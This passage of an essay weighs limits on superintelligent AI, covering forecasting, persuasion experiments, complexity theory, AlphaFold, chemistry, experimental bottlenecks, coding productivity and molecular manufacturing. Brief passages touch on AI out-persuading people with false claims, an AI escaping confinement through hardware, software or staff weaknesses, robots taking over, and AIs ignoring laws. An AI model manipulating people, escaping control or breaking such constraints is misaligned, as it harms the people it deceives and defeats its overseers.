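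Alexander then used a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He compared AI with earlier advances in forecasting and in chess, and got three guesses at the highest score an AI could reach: 56, 65 and 85. If a market gave a 50 percent chance to something that was going to happen, AIs with those scores would on average put the chance at 54, 56 or 62 percent. He calls this napkin maths, and the chess comparison is weak because chess has no hidden information. Still, the estimates illustrate how both sides could be partly right, since AI might forecast clearly better than any human and still be wrong about many elections.

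Forecasting accurately is also not yet enough to know what to do. A government usually wants to know what will happen if it adopts a policy. About a year ago, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on these "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there told Alexander they thought AI was still worse than the top humans at answering "if" questions.

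### Experiments on persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

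The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best persuaders in every group below except the first. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group shifted people's opinions, compared with the control group, and how much further the AIs shifted them.

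| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They learned to make more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. No individual human did better than the AIs' average.

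The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. The number of checkable claims in each group correlated closely with how persuasive the group was, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

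This result gives some support to both sides. Per word, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion, as one would expect if people were close to a limit on the quality of argument. But an AI does not have to write slowly, and speed seems to have been decisive in written persuasion, although Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed it as irrelevant in most areas.

The effects faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Shifting a group's average opinion is also very different from controlling one person. These experiments don't contradict the idea that chaos in the brain protects people from precise, long-term manipulation.

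The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

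Narayanan and Kapoor had already ruled out donations as a test of whether AI can persuade people to act against their self-interest. They discussed an earlier study in which an AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often donate of their own accord. The objection is stronger when only £1 is at stake. The policy conversations don't meet the terms of the prediction either, because people give up nothing by changing a survey answer.

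So the prediction about persuasion survives as worded, but the reason they gave for it looks much weaker. They expected people to be close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, yet the AI moved opinions nearly twice as far as professional canvassers did and raised three times as much money. Anyone who still expects a ceiling at the human level when self-interest is at stake needs to explain why. Perhaps people become much more careful when they have something to lose. But fraudsters already talk some victims out of their life savings, and nobody has measured whether an AI would be better at this than a skilled criminal. No ethics committee would approve that experiment, so the first good evidence may come from police investigations of real fraud.

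## Problems that are hard for any computer

Some problems take too many steps for a computer to solve, even if it has every relevant fact. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through 22 cities, starting from her own, and knows the distance between each pair. She can visit the other 21 in 21 × 20 × … × 1 different orders. Each order has the same length as its reverse, which leaves about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ routes to compare. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would take about 800 years to check them all.

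The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Newspapers often cite the number of possible routes as evidence that even small cases are hopeless. The Washington Post, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998*, claimed that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities. The claim is wrong because a computer doesn't have to check the routes one at a time. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the best routes through small groups of cities and uses them to find the best routes through larger groups. It takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, so a laptop can solve 22 cities in about 2 billion steps, which takes a few seconds.

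But 2ⁿ grows fast. With 100 cities, the Held–Karp method would take about 10³⁴ steps, or 4 × 10¹⁷ years at a billion steps per second. In more than sixty years, nobody has found a method that is much faster on every possible set of distances.

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. For example, anyone can add up the distances on a route to check whether the total is under 1,000 km. A problem belongs to P if a computer can also find the answer quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, so a quick method for it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP.

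Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but nearly all computer scientists expect that P and NP are different. A quick method for any one of the thousands of known NP-hard problems would show that they are equal, yet decades of work have not produced one. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) explains that a practical method would break nearly all the encryption used on the internet and would let a computer find proofs that mathematicians have sought for a century.

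### The same wall for every reasoner

Raye points out that if P and NP are different, they are different "for every possible reasoner". Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, uses this to argue against people who fear superintelligence. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, complains that they grant a superintelligence godlike computing power and argue only about whether it could act in the physical world. He thinks hard problems would limit it long before that question arose.

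The argument has force. If a task requires searching through 2ⁿ cases, a billion times more computing adds only about 30 to the largest n a computer can handle, because a billion is about 2³⁰. A computer that checks a billion cases per second checks about 2⁵⁵ in a year. Lloyd's imaginary one-kilogram computer, which runs as fast as physics allows, would check about 2¹⁹³. It is 5 × 10⁴¹ times faster, yet it could handle an n only three and a half times as large. Trying every possible 256-bit encryption key, a common length today, would still take it about 7 × 10¹⁸ years.

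So where hardness applies, it is a much tighter limit than the speed of light or the energy needed to erase a bit. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lays out the further argument sceptics usually want to make, that if the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, it will gain only slightly greater rewards, and its long-term effect on the world will be small.

When agents compete, one can beat another at a problem that is hard for any computer without solving it perfectly. Go, played on a board of any size, is at least as hard as every problem in NP, yet machines now beat the best people easily. Neither side plays perfectly, and the side with the better shortcuts wins. Aaronson makes the same point about robots, which wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to take over the world, only to have better imperfect methods than ours. People also rely on imperfect methods.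 When someone asked how humans manage to do mathematics if it is so hard, Aaronson answered in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that it is "an extremely hit-or-miss business".

### What a proof of hardness leaves open

A proof that a problem is NP-hard is about solving the problem exactly, as stated, in the worst case. A person with a practical goal may be able to avoid all three conditions.

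Real cases are often much easier than the worst case. In 2025 William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues found a walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that it is the shortest possible, given their table of walking times. The number of possible routes is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun's route-finding program found the best route within about a day. Proving that it was the best took about two more months. The team first solved an easier problem, in which the traveller may split himself and send half along one road and half along another. Every real route is also allowed in the easier problem, so no real route can be shorter than the easier problem's shortest answer. The team then kept adding rules that excluded split travellers but no real routes. Each rule could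 make the shortest answer longer, and where the rules were not enough, the team divided the problem into smaller ones. Eventually the shortest answer was as long as Helsgaun's route, which proved that no real route could be shorter. The whole job took about 44 years of processor time, shared among many processors.

The number of stops doesn't reliably predict how long such a proof will take. The proof for a tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States, which Cook's group finished in 2016, took about 231 years of processor time, five times as much as the Korean one. The group improved its methods between the two proofs, but it couldn't rule out that the Korean case just happened to be easier.

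Computers can handle much larger problems if a nearly perfect answer is enough. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a tour of 1,904,711 towns and other places that is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest possible. The university's *gaia2079471* reports a tour of 2,079,471 stars that is at most 0.00074 percent longer than the shortest. These results should also temper expectations of superintelligence, because no mind could shorten the world tour by more than 0.0471 percent. All the improvements between June 2003 and October 2025 shortened it by only 0.036 percent.

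Some problems are hard to solve even approximately. One is to set a group of switches so that they meet as many conditions as possible from a long list. Each condition names a position for each of three switches, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. Setting each switch by a coin toss meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no quick method can guarantee noticeably more than that, even when all the conditions can be met at once.

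Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases too. The LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* is right that NP-hardness concerns methods that must work on every case, but it goes too far when it claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. People who lose the key to an encrypted disk run into a practical limit. Aaronson adds that hard cases seem rarer than they are, because people don't attempt searches they believe are hopeless.

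Even then, an agent can often swap the hard problem for a different one. A spy who wants to read an encrypted message can guess the password if it is the name of the owner's cat, instead of searching 2²⁵⁶ keys. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks showed the US National Security Agency using, such as intercepting computers in the post to fit them with bugs, and tapping the private cables between data centres. None required a mathematical breakthrough. Such methods are a problem for Adams's suggestion that engineers should confine dangerous AIs behind hard problems, as cryptographers do with secrets. The mathematics might well hold, but an AI could still get out by exploiting weaknesses in the hardware, the software or the staff.

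### Protein folding and AlphaFold

Protein folding is a good test of the argument because sceptics cited it as a problem that would hold AI back, and an AI later largely succeeded at it. The technologist Ramez Naam, for instance, listed some cases of it among exponentially hard problems when he argued against a sudden leap in machine intelligence.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Mathematicians studied a simplified version in which the protein is a string of beads on a grid, some of which repel water. The task is to fold the string so that as many of the water-repelling beads as possible are next to one another. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this task is NP-hard on a three-dimensional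 grid.

Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second. They can do this because evolution has mostly kept the chains that fold easily, not because cells have a fast method for solving NP-hard problems. A protein that doesn't reliably fold into the right shape is usually useless or harmful. Some proteins still misfold, including prions, which cause fatal brain diseases.

In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, won a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 means a prediction is roughly as accurate as an experimental result. It had learned from about 170,000 known structures, which laboratories had collected over half a century. It also compared each protein with related proteins in other species. If a change at one position in the chain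 tends to accompany a change at another, the two positions probably touch when the protein folds.

AlphaFold 2 therefore learned regularities of the proteins that evolution has kept. It did not solve the bead puzzle for arbitrary strings, and Berger and Leighton's proof still holds. But the proof was a bad guide to what AI would achieve, because biologists mostly wanted to know about natural proteins. Believers in superintelligence should also account for AlphaFold's reliance on past experiments. It could replace a great many future ones only because people had already done the work behind the 170,000 structures.

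AlphaFold's limits have become clearer. In 2021 DeepMind's researchers reported that it made confident predictions for 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. Much of the rest probably has no fixed shape to predict. Other proteins switch between two shapes. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues found that AlphaFold correctly predicted the switch for only one of seven such proteins outside its training data.

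AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. A year later, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered some proteins so that a molecule should no longer bind to them. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still placed the molecule in the same position, as if relying on memorized positions rather than the forces that hold molecules there. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, claimed that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on difficult cases unlike the training data. It did not release the system, so outsiders could not check the claim.

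### Chemistry without a shortcut

Calculating how electrons behave is a harder test. The physicist titotal, who disputed the claim about the falling apple, argues from his own field that knowing the laws of physics doesn't make their consequences easy to compute. His example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and how much sunlight a solar cell can use. Physicists have known the equation that governs it since 1926.

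Every electron affects every other, so an exact description needs a number for each combination of their positions. On a grid with 10 points in each direction, one electron has 10³ possible positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, which gives 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists use approximations instead. A common one replaces all those combinations with the density of electrons at each point, and its cost grows as n³, where n is the number of electrons. A more accurate one grows as n⁴. titotal illustrates the difference by supposing that the cheaper method takes a minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer:

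| Electrons | Cheaper method (n³) | More accurate method (n⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The method that needs less computing power often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, even a full version of the more accurate method was off by 8 percent for diamond, which has a very simple structure.

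By the definition of P, both methods count as quick. A calculation can thus be out of reach without being NP-hard. The methods that chemists trust most for small molecules are worse still, with a cost that can grow as n⁷. Doubling the size of the molecule then multiplies the cost by 2⁷, or 128. With ten billion times more computing, chemists could handle a molecule larger by a factor of

(10¹⁰)^(1/7) ≈ 27.

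If they could manage 20 atoms before, they could now manage about 540, while most proteins have thousands.

People who expect more from a superintelligence reply that it could choose a different problem. Someone who wants a better LED can run a rough calculation on thousands of candidate materials and make a few of the promising ones in a laboratory, as titotal says his colleagues already do. She doesn't need the band gap of every conceivable material. Protein designers can similarly look for a chain whose fold is easy to predict, so they don't have to predict how an arbitrary chain will fold.

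Computational chemists are not convinced, because very able people have looked for a general shortcut for decades without finding one, despite large rewards for success. The shortcuts chemists do have depend on knowing which effects they can safely ignore, and they usually learn that from experiments. For example, the simplest n³ methods leave out a weak attraction between molecules that would matter a great deal in molecular machinery. An AI working in an area with no measurements might not be able to tell that its approximation had left out something important.

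They are probably right that there is no general shortcut. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast, exact version of the density method would solve problems at least as hard as any in NP, and probably too hard even for a quantum computer. But their proof uses electrons in specially arranged magnetic fields, which is another worst case. It doesn't show how well a good approximation could work for diamond.

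Chemists do keep finding shortcuts for particular kinds of molecule. Distant electrons in many molecules barely affect one another, and in 2013 Christoph Riplinger, Frank Neese and colleagues used this to approximate an n⁷ calculation for a small protein with 644 atoms. In 2025 Giulia Luise and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network on very accurate calculations for small molecules. It made the density method much more accurate at predicting the energy that holds such molecules together, with little extra computation. Like AlphaFold, the network learned from examples, but most of its examples came from calculations rather than experiments.

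Judging by the record, a superintelligence has good prospects wherever accurate examples are available, whether from experiments or from calculations on smaller systems. Nobody knows how far it would get by thought alone without such examples. titotal is right that there must be a limit to the accuracy anyone can achieve in a given time, but no one has worked out where it is for the materials engineers care about.

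### Processes that nobody can fast-forward

Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can learn the outcome without working through every step. His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under one such rule, rule 30, a single black cell grows into a pattern that looks random. As far as anyone knows, you have to compute more or less all the rows before the millionth to find it. Wolfram's argument relies on a general principle that he proposed and nobody has proved.

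He also tried to train a neural network to predict how such patterns continue. After training on 32 million examples, it was right where the pattern was simple, but elsewhere it was vaguely right and got the details wrong. The network had about 800,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much better learner could do.

Wolfram answers the question in his title with a firm no, because some questions will always require more computation than anyone has done. But he says that every irreducible process also has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, features that someone can predict with much less work, and he thinks AI could help find them. Science has mostly studied such features.

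Some processes that look complicated can be predicted without computing every step. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is black now. As a result, a cell's colour 2²⁰ steps from now, a little over a million, depends only on the current colours of the two cells 2²⁰ places to its left and right. Anyone who notices this can work out the colour from those two cells instead of computing all the steps in between.

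AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds. An atom-by-atom simulation advances about a femtosecond at a time, so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about a trillion steps, one after another. But AlphaFold does not predict the route the protein takes to its final shape, and a researcher who needs to know that route still has to simulate the steps or watch a real protein fold.

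## Experiments, materials and time

An air conditioner was physically possible in 1517, but nobody could have built one, even with a blueprint and a full course in thermodynamics. The builder would have needed an electric motor, a power supply, airtight metal tubing and a suitable fluid, and making those would have required other machines and materials that did not exist yet either. A superintelligence could similarly know exactly which device it wanted, and that it was physically possible, yet still have years of work ahead before anyone could build it.

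Experiments, shortages of materials and waiting already slow down very clever people, so they give sceptics a better argument than the laws of physics do. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the delay better thinking could remove.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that intelligence "may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust", yet he still expects AI to transform medicine. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts that these AIs would solve every scientific problem within days, but he also doubts that they would add very little.

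An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way. The returns to intelligence are the extra capability that a given increase in intelligence produces when other resources stay fixed. He lists five things that can keep these returns low: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical law.

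Experiments take time because cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace. Animal experiments take months, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Moderna, for example, settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until 18 December. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months, although it might have saved years in the earlier research that made the quick design possible.

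Human constraints accounted for some of those eleven months. The researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus in daily life. They could have had results sooner by infecting volunteers on purpose, but no regulator approved a Covid trial of that kind until 2021. Amodei expects an AI with good values to respect many constraints like this one. An AI willing to break laws or harm people could ignore them, so they limit the benefits of AI more reliably than its dangers.

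The other three limits are familiar. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, better forecasters can predict chaotic systems only slightly better, and intelligence cannot make a signal travel faster than light. In biology, Amodei thinks poor data quality is more often the problem than a lack of data. For example, a laboratory can measure thousands of proteins in a sample without learning which cells they came from.

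Amodei thinks that all of these limits except physical law will loosen with time. An AI might help to build a bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks that he still gives the limits too much weight, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around most of them. The question is fair, but finding and building a way around a limit also takes time.

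Amodei is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. He cites CRISPR, a bacterial immune system. By his account, biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

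The history of CRISPR is less encouraging. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA, but they didn't know what they were for. In 2005 three groups found that the stretches between the repeats match the DNA of viruses. They could find these matches only because other laboratories had by then sequenced enough viruses. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and by 2012 researchers had turned it into a programmable tool for cutting DNA. Cleverer biologists might have saved time at several of these steps, but they couldn't have saved all 25 years.

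### How a bottleneck limits the gain from faster thinking

A bottleneck is an input, such as experiments, materials or time, that limits a result however good the thinking is. Let s be the share of a project's time that faster thinking cannot shorten, and suppose that thinking becomes k times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − s, shrinks to (1 − s)/k. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

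speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

The part of a project that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole project can speed up. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. Suppose a ten-year project consists of seven years of thinking and three years of experiments. If thinking becomes 10 times as fast, the project finishes 2.7 times as fast. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, the project still takes three years, so it finishes only 3.3 times as fast. Going from thinking 100 times as fast to thinking infinitely fast saves less than four weeks.

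The usual reply is that better thinking also reduces s. If a superintelligence needed only half the experiments, the ten-year project would take a year and a half, which is 6.7 times as fast. If it needed a tenth of them, the project would take less than four months. Once thinking is fast, avoiding some of the experiments saves much more time than speeding up thinking further.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest ways an AI could get experimental results sooner. It could run many tests together, even if the combined results were very hard to untangle, because a fast mind could untangle them in little time. It could also build equipment that runs experiments faster.

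Testing compounds in mixtures can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds has some effect. A laboratory that tests them one at a time may need 999 tests. It could instead number the compounds in binary, with ten digits each, and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each mixture contains every compound whose number has a 1 in that place. The laboratory tests all ten mixtures at once and writes 1 for each that has the effect and 0 for each that doesn't. Written in order, the ten results are the number of the compound that has the effect.

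Even a superintelligence could not be sure of identifying one compound in 1,000 with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible combinations of results. Testing compounds in mixtures also fails if they interfere with one another. And the answer can't arrive before the tests finish, which might take a month.

Running experiments side by side helps much less when each result determines what to try next. Suppose every experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different follow-up. To get through two stages in the time of one, a laboratory must run the first experiment and all three possible follow-ups at once, for a total of four experiments. Three stages would require 13 experiments, and ten stages would require 29,524. An AI with a good theory could skip the unlikely branches, but it would sometimes guess wrong and have to go back.

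Protein design offers evidence that better methods can reduce the number of experiments needed. In 2022 Longxing Cao and colleagues at the University of Washington designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, and they had to test tens of thousands of designs for each target. A year later Joseph Watson and colleagues at the same university used an AI method that required testing fewer than 100 designs per target, and about 19 percent of them worked. Like AlphaFold, the new method had learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, so the reduction depended partly on earlier experiments.

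Amodei's tenfold increase is in the number of discoveries per year, which can rise because more projects run at once. Ten laboratories working on separate problems can make ten times as many discoveries as one, even if each project takes as long as before. The increase would require s to be below a tenth only if it had to come from finishing each project ten times sooner. If it comes from running more projects, the limit is the number of laboratories, which thinking alone does not increase.

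### More code but few more releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers record nearly every step of their work and adopted AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It found that AI tools increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases, the packaged versions of a program, by only 30 percent.

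Programmers often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy spell, so a before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and who had been similarly active on the corresponding date a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who seemed to be working without AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. They followed each pair for 30 weeks and compared each developer's output with that developer's average over the 11 weeks before adoption.

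As a check, they applied the same method to two products without AI. They judged that one had no lasting effect. The other raised activity by 23 percent, far less than the AI agents did.

The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's main code.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
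|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

The 180 percent is the sum of the three figures for commits. The 30 percent for releases leaves out agents working alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves. Leaving them out of the commits too gives a fairer comparison of about 140 percent more commits against 30 percent more releases, which is still a large gap. If that meant coding had become 2.4 times as fast and releasing 1.3 times as fast, s in the bottleneck formula would be about 0.6. Infinitely fast coding would then speed up releases by only about 1.7 times. This estimate is rough because a commit is not a fixed amount of work.

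Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which the bottleneck is even tighter. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean that it can't at all. If A times as much code reaches some stage of the work while human effort there stays the same, their model implies that the stage's output grows by a factor of

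[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),

where θ is the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent rise in the code that reaches the stage. If θ is 0.7, then 2.8 times as much code raises output by 44 percent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 49 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited code would raise output 3.3 times, the same limit that the bottleneck formula gives when s is 0.3. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the same kind of model for AI research itself, where the scarce input would be computing power for experiments.

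The study is good evidence that a large gain at one stage of a process can shrink to a small one by the end. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the bottleneck was mostly the human effort of reviewing and integrating code, which also consists of thinking. The AI tools of 2025 wrote much of the code but left much of the checking to people. A superintelligence would by definition be better at checking too, so that work would no longer count towards s.

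Some of the gap may also come from how the study measured output. Coding agents write wordier code, which inflates the line count, and a release can come long after the code that goes into it. The increase in releases also varied widely between tools, from 29 percent among adopters of Claude Code to almost none among adopters of two rival agents.

The last step depends on users, and faster programming doesn't give them more free time. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

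### Drexler's machines and Smalley's objections

Reviewing an experiment does not make it finish sooner, so work with physical materials is a harder test for superintelligent AI than software is. The most debated case is molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things by placing molecules exactly where a design requires. Many of the boldest predictions about superintelligence rely on it.

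In 1992 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a book of designs for such machines. His method, which he calls exploratory engineering, uses only known physics and parts that are easy to analyse, leaves wide safety margins, and sets aside the question of how anyone would build the first machine. Drexler analysed a computer that works by sliding diamond rods because the behaviour of rods was easier to calculate in 1992 than that of electric currents, though he didn't think this was the best possible computer. If the calculations are right, a design like this shows that technology could eventually do at least this much, but not how to get there or how long it would take.

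Exploratory engineering has had some success. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world could fit in a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide, using 100 atoms per bit. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50. Yudkowsky and Soares recount this in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to their book, and note that the storage element in a modern memory card is 0.6 mm wide and holds 1/57 as much data. Feynman was right about how much room there was for improvement, but one of the world's richest industries has not reached his figure after more than sixty years of work.

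The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to control perhaps a dozen atoms around the site as well as the one it was adding. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough of them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the machine and not come off where the machine tried to leave it.

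Smalley was also right to worry about speed. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so a single machine that placed a billion atoms per second would need 19 million years to assemble them. As Smalley recognised, the time would be much shorter if the machine could copy itself. After 60 doublings there would be about 10¹⁸ machines, which together could do the job in half a millisecond. Molecular manufacturing is therefore of little use for making anything large unless the machines can copy themselves. *Nature's Way* also takes the concern about speed seriously, because biological machines would have to work much faster than they do now to make industrial quantities of a material.

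Drexler answered the argument about fingers by pointing to the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins using instructions copied from DNA. A ribosome holds two molecules in the right position to react, without needing a finger on each atom. Every living cell contains ribosomes, so an argument that rules out all machines of this kind must be wrong.

In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that ribosomes and enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) can do this. But he argued that they need water, and that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in 1984 that some enzymes work in almost dry solvents. His argument about materials was stronger. Drexler had calculations for machines that would build with diamond, but nobody had built one.

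### What the ribosome proves

An existence proof is an example from nature or technology that shows a feat is physically possible. The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can build different things by following coded instructions. Tiny self-copying factories are also possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day.

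But the ribosome doesn't prove that a machine can build with diamond, survive in dry air or work much faster than a cell. Yudkowsky and Soares support those claims by pointing to the weaknesses of evolution. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful immediately, so it rarely redesigns anything. A nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, some fifteen feet, because it evolved from a nerve that took a direct route in fish. Proteins hold their shape mostly by weak forces, which makes them easier for evolution to adjust but also soft. Engineers don't have to work this way, and their aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds.

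They suggest that proteins could make slightly better tools, which could then make even better ones. The first step has some precedent, because proteins already guide the growth of bone and wood, which are much harder than most proteins.

This is a good argument that biology falls well short of what physics allows, but it gives weaker support to any particular design, because weak forces also have advantages. A machine that repeatedly picks up and releases parts needs bonds it can easily break, and stronger bonds make Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem worse.

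In 2023 titotal reviewed the results of attempts to build with diamond-like materials. The main one, the Nanofactory Collaboration, started in the early 2000s and hoped to have factories on the market by 2030. Nearly all of its published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms failed to stay on the surface in four out of five simulations with one version of the tool, and in every simulation with another. A later paper claimed that a more advanced simulation had succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

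Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty and his colleagues at the University of Nottingham began in 2008 and spent ten months trying to see the atoms on a diamond surface, but got only a few blurred images. Without a clear image, they couldn't tell whether a tool had put an atom in the right place, so they switched to silicon. None of the calculations about the best tool had addressed the difficulty of getting a clear image. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that researchers could push atoms around on a surface with probes but had not yet built even a simple three-dimensional structure.

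titotal guessed that molecular manufacturing would take at least another 60 years at the current pace, if it ever came. People who believe in it have made much bolder guesses. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected it by 2010 at the latest.

This record shows that the problem is very hard for people. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because ten months in one laboratory is tiny compared with the effort millions of tireless researchers might make. Diamond may also be the wrong material. Chemists have had more success with DNA, which they can design to fold into boxes and other shapes, and one team has built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and sets it down elsewhere. titotal himself thinks a self-replicator more impressive than bacteria is very likely possible, though he doesn't know how much more impressive it could be.

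### Could a design work without repeated trials?

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that inventing new kinds of molecular machines is "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they do not expect the testing to take very long. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that this badly underestimates the difficulty, and that the work would require focused research in the best laboratories. A new kind of molecular machine would involve molecules that nobody has studied, and exact simulations of chemistry are out of reach. Measurements of other molecules might not include the information the AI needed.

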